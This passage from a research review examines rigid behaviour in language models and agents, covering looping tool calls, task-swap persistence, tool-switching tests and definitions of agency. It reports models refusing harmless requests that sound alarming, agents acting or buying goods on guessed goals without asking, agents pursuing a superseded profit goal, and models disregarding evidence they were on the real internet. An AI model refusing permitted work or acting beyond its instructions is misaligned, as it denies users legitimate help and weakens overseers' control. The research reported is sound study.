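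The most direct control is to tell the model that there is no misprint. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of this hint on the changed contest problems. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, with an uncertainty of about 7 points on each figure. If the model had failed only because it suspected a misprint, the hint should have helped more. But some of the remaining failures may have nothing to do with familiar wording, because the changed problems may just be hard. Retelling the problems with a different story would help settle this. It would also remove the suspicion of a misprint, since a story about football fans doesn't look like a badly copied puzzle about chameleons.

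Another control is to narrow the range of possible answers, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did for 43 open-ended variants. In one, a man's dog crosses a river without a bridge and without wetting its fur. The stock answer is that the river is frozen, but the changed version takes place on a hot, rainy day. The original wording asks how the dog crossed, while the narrower version asks whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely. This prevents a model from losing marks for an ingenious answer that nobody foresaw, but it also suggests the bald dog, which the model might never have thought of.

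### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A stock response can also be a refusal. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some models also refuse harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a common test for this, contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones and 200 that are unsafe, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026).

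*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 59% for harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% for plain ones, but treats the difference as an upper bound because the two sets also differed in style. Newer commercial models do much better on the well-known tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six of them in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, on several public sets of harmless requests that sound alarming, and found few needless refusals on the classic sets. Because these sets have been public for years, developers may have trained their models on them or on similar requests. Newly written requests would better test whether the models now respond to a request's meaning.

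Rewording a refused request in plain language serves the same purpose as retelling a puzzle. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a program but explains how to close one that has stopped responding, the wording caused the refusal. The test also needs requests that the model should refuse, because a model that answers everything would otherwise pass. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how 19 models respond to 141 requests about biological research, includes a separate set of 15 requests for this purpose.

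Identical wording is not good evidence that a refusal is automatic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason were identical, and that newer models vary their wording more. But a company can send the same rejection letter to every unsuccessful applicant after reading each application carefully. Varied wording isn't good evidence of careful judgment either, since a model can refuse a harmless request in different words every time.

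## Software agents that repeat the same step

A language model becomes a software agent when a surrounding program lets it act through tools, such as a web search or a command that opens a file. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, and the program runs it and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before writing its next call. This continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. An agent can make the same call repeatedly even though, unlike a model that loops on its own text, it receives outside input after each call.

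### Five steps from a log

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments (the details of the call, such as a file name) and gets exactly the same result. In one of the paper's logs, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid asked three times for the next unvisited server. It got the same coordinates each time because it hadn't yet marked that server as visited.

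The definition is easy to apply to a log. In this invented example, an agent is waiting for a piece of software to build.

| Step | Call | Result | Looping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check build 7 | running | no |
| 2 | open settings file | port 80 | no |
| 3 | check build 7 | running | yes |
| 4 | check build 7 | failed: port 80 in use | no |
| 5 | open settings file | port 80 | yes |

Step 4 repeats a call but returns a new result, so it doesn't meet the definition. Step 5 is wasted because the agent already had the answer and the file hadn't changed. Step 3 is a false alarm, because the agent had to check again to learn that the build was still running. The definition treats every identical result as uninformative, which is wrong when the agent is waiting for a change.

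OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses a stricter rule that flags an agent as stuck only when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. This rule avoids this false alarm but misses step 5.

### How often agents repeat themselves

In January 2026, a network of government AI institutes published tests of two unnamed models, E and F, on cybersecurity puzzles. Model F made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, and model E did so in 28.9% (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

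The rule counts repeated calls but ignores their results. In one example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times. It could have been stuck in a loop or walking three steps north, depending on what the terminal returned. The rule also misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls.

Model E repeated itself more often than model F but also solved more puzzles, 67.5% against 56.5% on the easier of the two sets. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, while model E did so in fewer than 10%. This may partly explain model F's lower repetition rate, because an agent that quits early has less time to repeat itself.

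In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with success task by task. They studied Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning, so their figures may not apply to full language-model agents. They counted a step as repeated from the third time Jev took the same action in the same observed situation. Each run could last up to 100 actions.

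| Simulated tasks | Runs with repeated steps | Of these, failed | Runs without | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 44 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Finding things with a map | 64 | 61 | 36 | 0 |
| Cooking | 51 | 44 | 49 | 2 |

Jev still succeeded in 14 of the 44 household tasks with repeated steps, so repetition is a warning sign rather than proof of failure. The table also doesn't show that repetition caused the failures. All 30 failed household runs lasted the full 100 actions, so an agent that was stuck for any reason had plenty of time to repeat itself.

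### Does breaking the loop help?

A better test of cause is to stop the repetition and see whether the agent succeeds more often. Yu and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, a program replaced each repeated action with the best alternative on Jev's own list. In the second, a language model took over for up to two actions and then handed control back. These are the success rates, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model:

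| | Household | Map | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Repeats replaced | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Brief takeovers | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |

Replacing the repeated steps helped, so the loops were causing some of Jev's failures, but replacement alone wasn't enough. In the map tasks, takeovers solved far more tasks than replacement did, even though they left 282 repeated steps and replacement cut the number from 5,462 to 42.

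In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When it was about to examine the microwave for a third time in the same situation, the language model took over, opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, it had still not finished at step 100. Another action from Jev's list might also have ended the repetition, but Jev needed to undo its mistake as well.

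Loops also seem to be a good time to intervene. In a separate comparison using another language model, 99% of the map tasks were solved when loops triggered the takeovers, compared with 74% when takeovers happened at random moments. The language model took about the same number of actions in both cases. But the random takeovers lasted only one action each, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Some mistakes also don't cause a loop until it is too late to fix them. When GPT-6 Astra helped with the cooking tasks, all 17 remaining failures followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as ruining an ingredient.

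Noise may also interrupt loops. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), a language model directed a robot arm trying to open a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Whether one part could move depended on the positions of the others. OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with either camera images or an exact description of the parts' positions, but it reached that rate in 11 steps with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description.

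Zenkri and Brock suspected that misreading the images had helped, so in a simulation they gave another model, GPT-4o, false reports of what its actions had done. Its success rate was 23.3% with accurate reports and about 2.85 times as high when 40% of the reports were false. The rate fell again when more than 40% were false. Trials at the 40% level were also the least likely to contain a repeated sequence of three or more actions. The correlation between such sequences and success was −0.69.

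This correlation can't show that the model succeeded because it looped less. A solved trial presumably ends early, which leaves less time for repetition. False reports could also help in other ways, such as by prompting the model to retry a part it had written off. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the reports accurate and interrupting the loops directly, as Yu and colleagues did. Both models are also old by now.

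### Missing records and ignored ones

An agent that repeats a call only because it no longer has the first result isn't following a rigid routine. Results get lost on long tasks, where many programs save space by replacing older history with a summary. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on coding problems run as sequences of tool calls. The model looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history and in 57.3% with summaries.

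One experiment tested whether missing records caused the repetition. At 300 points where the model was about to act, it was given the history either with or without the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Many repeats therefore happen because the record is missing, and a better summary might prevent them.

But in 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its history word for word. These runs are better candidates for rigid behaviour, though the model's choices still depended partly on what had happened before. It repeated the call in 16.5% of samples at points where it had previously looped, if the record was present, compared with 51.7% at points where the same call had already returned a different result and trying again was therefore reasonable.

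### When the surrounding program is at fault

The program around the model can also cause endless repetition. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In the most common kind, the program keeps retrying after an error. For instance, in NVIDIA's code for a virtual assistant, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, no matter how many times this has failed.

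Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents loop, because Hou and colleagues read the code without running the agents and deliberately left out repetition that arises only from the model's choices. Limiting the number of turns fixes the fault in the program, but a model that tends to repeat itself will still fail, only after fewer wasted turns.

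A broken test environment can make a reasonable agent look stuck. One agent in the joint testing exercise announced that it was giving up because the system didn't respond, called the tool for giving up, and then did the same on the next turn. If that tool should have ended the run, the fault may lie with the test environment. In another case, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues searched the logs for signs of such problems and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

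Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use separate categories for unjustified repetition, failure to stop after finishing a task, and errors while a tool is running. To decide which category a log belongs in, a tester can keep the history fixed and change one part of the system. If a different model given the same history stops repeating the step, the original model is probably at fault. If a correct call also returns an error, the tester should repair the tool before judging the model.

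### Training an agent on its own repeats

Chen and colleagues also used loops as training material. Their method, DeLoop, searches an agent's logs for a looping step and then for the first later step that is a different call and not a loop. In the server example, the bad step is asking for the next server again and the good one is marking the server as visited. DeLoop pairs both with the history just before the bad step. Nobody has to label the steps or know whether the agent solved the task. For Qwen3-8B, 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs.

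The training then increases this margin:

margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the good step) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the bad step)

Suppose the good step and the bad step each start with a probability of 0.3. Doubling the probability of the good step gives a margin of ln 2, or 0.69, and so does halving the probability of the bad step. The method can therefore succeed by making the good step more likely or just by making the bad step less likely.

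These are the results with summarised histories, before and after training:

| Model | Runs with loops | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, which is only part of the explanation. Within steps six to ten, the share of Qwen3-8B's steps that were loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

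The smallest model needed much less compute to run after training but got hardly better at its tasks. When Chen and colleagues restarted it from 250 points where it had looped, it repeated the old call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%. It took the good step recorded in the log in roughly a fifth of cases, about as often as before, but it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. So it had mostly learned to stop repeating itself, often by finishing early. The larger models solved more tasks, though this mostly made up for what they had lost when summaries replaced their full histories.

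Training reduced useless repeated calls from 24.9% to 2.5% of steps, but it also reduced useful ones, which returned something new, from 10.6% to 5.8%. That is a worthwhile tradeoff in these tasks, but it could hurt an agent whose job is to keep checking for a change.

Chen and colleagues tested a program that blocked each repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block, and solved no more tasks. The replacement program in the Jev experiments worked better, perhaps because it supplied another action instead of leaving the model to find one.

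### Routines on purpose

If an agent handles the same kind of request every day, working out the procedure from scratch each time is wasteful and can produce different answers. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that agents turn such work into fixed scripts, which it calls habits. A guard checks each request and runs the script if the request fits; otherwise, a reasoning model handles it.

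Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, asked four reasoning models to turn 42 questions into database queries, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same query all three times for 26 questions, and the other models did so for 11 to 13. Comparing the wording of queries overstates how inconsistent the models were, because two differently worded queries can return the same answer. The models were right all three times on 76 to 86% of the questions. A scripted version that replaced the model gave identical output in five repeats of each of 456 requests. It also used 14 to 56% fewer tokens per request, depending on the model it replaced, and the savings made up for writing the script after 7 to 53 uses.

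The weak point is the guard, which decides whether a question goes to a script or to the reasoning model. The first version looked for fixed phrases and recognised none of 40 reworded questions, so they all went to the reasoning model. This was safe but didn't reduce the use of that model. A second version used a small language model to choose the script and fill in the details. It accepted 39 of the 40 questions and answered one of those incorrectly. When asked about "product-category support tickets", it searched for a category called "product-category" instead of "product" and reported 0 tickets when there were 19. On 80 questions designed to be confusing, it accepted 50 and answered 13 of those incorrectly.

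A reasoning model that misreads a question may get it right the next time, but a script given the wrong details will return the same wrong answer every time. No consistency test would catch this error. Weber and Taneja's main check on new scripts would usually miss it too, because it compares the sequence of tool calls with the reasoning model's but ignores the values in them. That check could not have caught 11 of the 13 errors.

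They also suggest testing the scripts now and then by outcome devaluation in a simulation, as a safeguard. A plain script has no record of what its result is worth, so the guard or another part of the system would have to stop it when the result became worthless.

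## Software agents that carry on when the task or the tools change

An agent that doesn't repeat itself can still be running a routine if it works smoothly through a task nobody has set or relies on tools that have stopped working. Two experiments from 2026 created these situations, one by altering the task partway through and the other by silently changing which tools worked.

### A task that reads "xxxx"

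Liu and colleagues took 400 situations from the middle of recorded runs in simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged, including the earlier actions and the current observation. The instructions explicitly allowed the model to either act or ask the user a question. Five models responded ten times to each situation. The table shows how often they acted without asking what the task was.

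| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

An agent's earlier actions often suggest what to do next. If the agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, opening the safe is an obvious step. If it has only picked up the phone, it still has to choose a destination. In household situations with an obvious next step, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% where a choice remained. The figures were 60% and 2% in the science environment, and 100% and 89% in the shop. Liu and colleagues sorted existing situations into these groups rather than adding or removing the cue, so the groups may differ in other ways too.

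### Guessing the task from the context

These results don't yet show a rigid routine. A rigid routine would continue whether or not the next step was obvious, but in the household and science environments GPT-5.6-Sol usually asked when it couldn't guess. Guessing can also be sensible, because the recorded actions came from runs in which the agent knew the real task, so they are evidence of what that task was. Someone who takes over a colleague's half-finished job can often work out the rest in the same way.

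However, agents could ask without penalty here, so guessing made sense only when a mistake would do little harm, as with opening a safe but not with making a purchase. In one shopping situation, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal wasn't stated. Because the previous action had selected grey curtains, it assumed that grey was a requirement and bought them.

Some models clearly acknowledged that the task was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 920 of its 960 shopping actions, and another model classified all 920 as depending on details DeepSeek didn't have. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely acknowledged the missing task, but it also returned far less of its reasoning, so its rate can't be compared with DeepSeek's. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes similar behavior with false tool results, which agents often adopted even though their reasoning sometimes questioned the result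 or stated the correct answer.

In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues measured the harm from guessing over a whole run. They gave the agents incomplete or contradictory tasks, and supplied the full task if an agent asked for what was missing. The agent asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 runs.

Incomplete task descriptions did little harm in the household environment. When instructions such as "Put a kettle in the shelf" were cut to "kettle shelf", GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%, although it never asked a question. In the science environment, the edit could remove the rule for which box to choose, and the success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 62 science tasks with the full description but failed them with the incomplete one. In 59 of those failures it had asked nothing, although a single question would have supplied the missing rule.

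### Swapping one task for another

When the task is "xxxx", it is hard to call any particular action wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a stronger test, replacing the original task with a different one while keeping the history and the current observation. They used 458 feasible new tasks for which the recorded next action was unsuitable. In the shop, they changed only one option, such as a colour, and kept the same product and price limit.

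They fine-tuned seven open models, which means they trained them further, in this case to reproduce recorded responses. During training, they tracked the persistence rate, here the share of all responses that repeat the recorded action. The table shows the rate for four of the seven models before training and after 800 steps.

| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
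| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The exception was Qwen3-4B in the shop. Training that model by trial and error instead raised its persistence there from 10.0% to 34.8%.

Some of the increase may come from models that seldom produced the recorded action before training, even for the original task, and so could seldom persist in it. Comparing the final models with those at step 20, which had presumably learned the expected format, reduces this problem, and persistence still rose in the same 20 combinations.

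Low persistence also didn't guarantee a good response. After training on all three environments together, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in only 7.2% of household responses, but took the step the researchers had verified as correct in only 13.3%. Other steps may also have been correct, so the actual share of correct responses could be higher.

### Restating the task and ignoring it

One possible remedy is to have the model restate the task before it acts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that all began this way, but persistence still rose during training. In one test, the agent was at a drawer holding a phone, and the new task was to put two phones in the safe. It restated the new task correctly and then put the phone in the drawer, as in the recorded run. The test covers only the next action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected the mistake afterwards.

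Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, followed agents for longer after a change of task. Their agents traded simulated stocks for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions and let the agents continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually did too.

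Nothing in the conversation indicated the change, so after the edit the agent appeared from the record to have been disobeying its instructions from the start. An agent might reasonably suspect that the instruction was wrong and the record was right, just as a model may suspect a misprint in a famous puzzle. Swapping the task in Liu and colleagues' test creates the same conflict.

Sensible inference can't explain every case of following the record, though. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of the same trading task, filled the record with examples of the agent giving meaningless responses. The more examples it included, the further agents strayed from their instructions. Agents can't infer what the user wants from meaningless responses, so this looks more like copying.

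### What the attention measurements can tell us

Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that training weakens the influence of the task. As a language model writes, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers measured:

task attention = average weight from a response token to a task token, across all layers and attention heads

Each model received the same 500 prompts and responses per environment at every stage of training, so any change in attention had to come from the model and not from differences in what it wrote. As training progressed, attention to the task generally fell, while attention to the current observation rose. In the median combination of model and environment, attention to the task fell in 77% of individual attention heads.

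This fits the idea that training teaches a model to predict the next action from the scene, but the evidence is indirect. Later tokens can carry information about the task, so a model may use the task with little direct attention to it. The researchers also measured attention and persistence on different cases, and they call the link between the two only descriptive. A stronger test would block the connections from the task to the response, as Zhang and colleagues did with robot arms, and check whether the actions change.

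### Penalising a model that ignores the task

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training. The cost of a response is the average of −ln(probability) over its tokens, so a response that the model considers likely has a low cost. The method takes the recorded response and compares its cost under a similar but different task with its cost under the original task:

ratio = cost under the other task ÷ cost under the original task

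penalty = 0.3 × max(0, ln(ratio before training) − ln(current ratio))

Suppose the model's loss on a response before training is 1.5 under the other task and 1.0 under the original, a ratio of 1.5. Once the model has learned the response well, the losses are 0.22 and 0.20, a ratio of 1.1, so it now predicts nearly the same response whatever the task. The penalty is 0.3 × (ln 1.5 − ln 1.1), or about 0.09. There would be no penalty if the loss under the other task were 0.30 or more.

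The penalty raised average success on kinds of task left out of training from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are averages over three training runs. The other task has to be similar to the original. Qwen3-8B solved 32.3% of the science tasks when the other task was similar, compared with 24.7% when it was random and 25.4% without the penalty. A random task may be so different that the recorded response is already unlikely, which leaves the model little to learn.

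The method also reduced persistence but didn't eliminate it. With a version of the method for trial-and-error training, Qwen3-4B's final persistence was 8.6% instead of 12.6% in the household environment, and 28.4% instead of 34.8% in the shop.

### Card sorting with tools

The second experiment keeps the task the same but changes which tools work. It is modelled on the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which psychologists use to measure how flexibly people adapt. The participant matches cards by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. Perseveration means continuing to use a rule after feedback has shown that it is wrong.

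Language models have improved at card tasks in which the rule changes. According to *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), earlier models kept returning to the old rule no matter how long they had been exposed to the new one. But Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that the best models they tested matched or exceeded a group of 11 people when the cards were described in text.

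In Ye's *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), an agent schedules a series of meetings in one long session. It has 15 tools for finding a free time, split into three groups of five (A, B and C). All the tools do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and tools in the other groups return a failure with no explanation.

| Turns | Working group |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | A |
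| 16–40 | B |
| 41–65 | A again, B still or C for the first time, each in a separate copy |
| 66–90 | A, B or C, in separate copies of the two runs that changed at turn 41 |

The copies start from the same saved session, so they share the same history up to the split. One copy at each split keeps the same working group as the no-change control. Ye measured the results at nine endpoints, three after turn 65 and six after turn 90, and ran the schedule 16 times for each of four models.

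The main measure, accuracy, is calculated by taking the share of lookup calls that go to the working group in each period after the first change and multiplying these shares together. Suppose an agent calls one tool from A and one from B in every turn while B is working. Its share is 0.5, and after two such periods its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though it found a working tool in every turn. Ye therefore also recorded the share of turns in which the agent completed the task, which required at least one call to the working group, the necessary supporting tools and no forbidden action. A third measure is how often an agent called exactly the same groups in every turn of a period.

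### When low accuracy is hedging

The table compares the copies in which C took over at turn 41 with those in which B kept working. The second column covers all periods after a change or a control split.

| Model | Same groups in every turn | Accuracy: B stays | Accuracy: C takes over | Completed: B stays | Completed: C takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 66% of periods | 0.22 | 0.06 | 100% | 60% |
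| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 66% | 0.64 | 0.15 | 80% | 39% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 50% | 0.82 | 0.38 | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 98% | 87% |

After the change, GPT-5.5 was much less accurate than deepseek-v4-pro but completed the most tasks. It usually called C together with other groups, and it called all three in 51% of turns. Its accuracy was low even when nothing had changed, so a low score alone doesn't show that it failed to adapt. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test of six runs, completing 99% of turns after C took over, although only about a third of its lookup calls went to C.

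Calling several groups is a reasonable precaution when tools have failed before and a lookup does no harm. Ye notes that it also slows the agent and can exceed a service's call limits. With tools that send messages or spend money, it could do damage. An agent could complete just as many tasks with fewer calls by trying the last tool that worked first, and others only if it failed.

The number of groups an agent calls also depends on how the tools are described. In another part of the study, the agent had five cloud storage groups available. GPT-5.5 called all five in every turn when the descriptions presented them as complementary parts of a service, but only 1.15 on average when they were presented as rival providers. In the complementary version, the agent read that it needed all the groups to get complete information, so it was following instructions when it called them all.

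### Stuck on the old tools, or never settled

An agent can fail after a change without persisting with an old routine, because it may never have had one. Ye therefore checked whether each agent had settled on B before C took over, meaning that at least 80% of its lookup calls over the previous five turns had gone to B. deepseek-v4-pro had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and gemini-3.5-flash-lite in 10. In those runs, when the agents failed to call C, they nearly always went back to B, as a perseverating person would. mimo-v2.5 had settled on B in only 2 of 16 runs, so persisting with B can't explain most of its failures.

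In the log of one deepseek-v4-pro run, the agent chose A at the start and stayed with it after B took over. When C took over, the agent tried two tools from A, noted "All failed", took a time from the tool that compares time zones, and drafted the invitation. It repeated this for the next 25 turns, changing only the names and dates.

This is a good candidate for a rigid routine, but the failed lookups may have had no visible consequences. In another run, deepseek-v4-pro received the same request, tried all three groups, found that C worked, and proposed the same time and room as the first agent. The first agent had managed this without a working lookup tool, so it had little reason to search for one. A better test would make the correct meeting time available only from the group that works.

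### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and not mix groups in the same turn. The table shows average accuracy and how often the agent left out the working group when that group was new.

| Model | Accuracy | Turns without the working group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
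| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

The first two models could track the changes when told how, so their earlier behaviour wasn't due to inability. But GPT-5.5's improvement is smaller than it looks, because it had already completed most tasks and much of the gain in accuracy must come from following the instruction not to mix groups. The result doesn't show whether the other two models couldn't carry out the strategy or just didn't follow the instruction.

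More informative error messages hardly helped. When failed tools returned a message saying they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one schedule was 0.05, compared with 0.06 with the original message, and deepseek-v4-pro's was 0.34, compared with 0.36. Each test had only four or five runs with the new message, and the word "temporarily" may also have encouraged the agents to retry the same tools later.

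Switching after one failure is the best strategy in Ye's test because a group either works or doesn't. It would be a mistake with tools that sometimes fail by chance. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), models chose repeatedly between one option that gave a reward 75% of the time and another that gave one 25% of the time. At the least random setting, Gemini 2.5 switched after about 1% of losses. It earned 74.2 rewards in 100 rounds, close to the 75 it would earn on average by always choosing the better option. Switching so rarely would work badly if the odds changed, which this experiment didn't test.

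*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of failure. Agents first had to work out what each of 28 tools did, because the tools had meaningless names. In one condition, calls randomly timed out and the agent should have tried again. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 71.8% of timeouts and completed all 20 runs. In another condition, a quarter of the names moved to different tools between tasks, and Toh and colleagues counted calls to outdated names as a sign of inertia.

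This count can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 outdated calls per task and again completed every run, while GPT-5.4 Mini made only 0.02 and didn't solve any tasks. An agent that has learned what a tool does will naturally try the old name first, which is also how it discovers that the name has changed. Agents that give up early make few outdated calls because they make few calls overall.

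### Noticing a change and acting on it

An agent can fail after a change because it doesn't notice it, because it notices but doesn't adapt, or because the changed task is harder. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, separated these possibilities with three versions of each task, all carried out by typing commands into a computer. The first was the original. In the second, something that a successful solution had relied on no longer held, for instance because a folder had become read-only. The third had the same change, but the instructions mentioned it without saying what to do about it. The researchers then calculated how much of the loss the warning recovered:

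recovery = (score with warning − score without warning) ÷ (original score − score without warning)

If an agent scores 90% on the originals, 50% after an unannounced change and 80% with the warning, it recovers 30 of the 40 percentage points it lost, or 75%.

On the easiest of three task sets, the average score of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% after the unannounced change. GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The warning recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, so the agents could often do the changed task once they knew what had changed. GPT-5.5 has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers kept only changed tasks that it had solved at least once.

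The agents often noticed the change without a warning. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of runs, according to a model that read the logs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often retried what had already failed. Agents can also keep their existing view of their situation despite evidence of a change. In a September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and not in the simulation they had been told about.

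Trial-and-error training on the unchanged tasks raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from 36.3% to 56.9%, but raised its score on the changed tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, the model scored 59.8% on the unchanged tasks and 29.5% on the changed ones. They then trained it to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which raised those scores to 64.3% and 37.9%.

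## Agents tested for pursuit of a goal

Passing a perturbation test shows only that an agent responds to one particular change. Researchers have therefore also looked for positive evidence of goal pursuit by defining it formally and searching for plans inside trained networks.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

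Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right from the middle of three squares. On a quarter of its moves, it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and the mouse has to choose without knowing which. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

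Going left is better if the experimenter usually puts the cheese there, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips on three moves out of four. A mouse that is an agent in this sense will switch to left in either case, once it has had a chance to learn about the change. The definition therefore covers both the value of a result and the link between action and result, which the rat experiments tested separately.

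A further change tests whether the mouse seeks a position for its own sake or as a means of getting the cheese. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it had been adjusting its position only to get the cheese.

Many trained agents don't meet this definition because they stop learning when training ends. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, but designers who knew this would have built a different one. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with its design process. Likewise, a frozen game-playing policy usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. By the same reasoning, natural selection could have adapted the goose's pull to her circumstances even if the goose herself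 can't adapt it.

It isn't always clear what counts as a change of policy. When the food moves to cell 1 and policy C follows it, researchers might say either that C has adapted to a new world or that it has applied its old rule to a new observation. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues' method gives different answers for two descriptions of essentially the same system. MacDermott also co-wrote the paper by Kenton and colleagues.

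### Every routine maximises something

Any behaviour maximises some reward, so we can't conclude that an agent pursues a goal just because it acts as though it were maximising one. Policy A replays "right, right, right, eat", so it gets a perfect score if we award one point for exactly that sequence and nothing for any other. We could invent a similar reward for a sprinkler or the rock.

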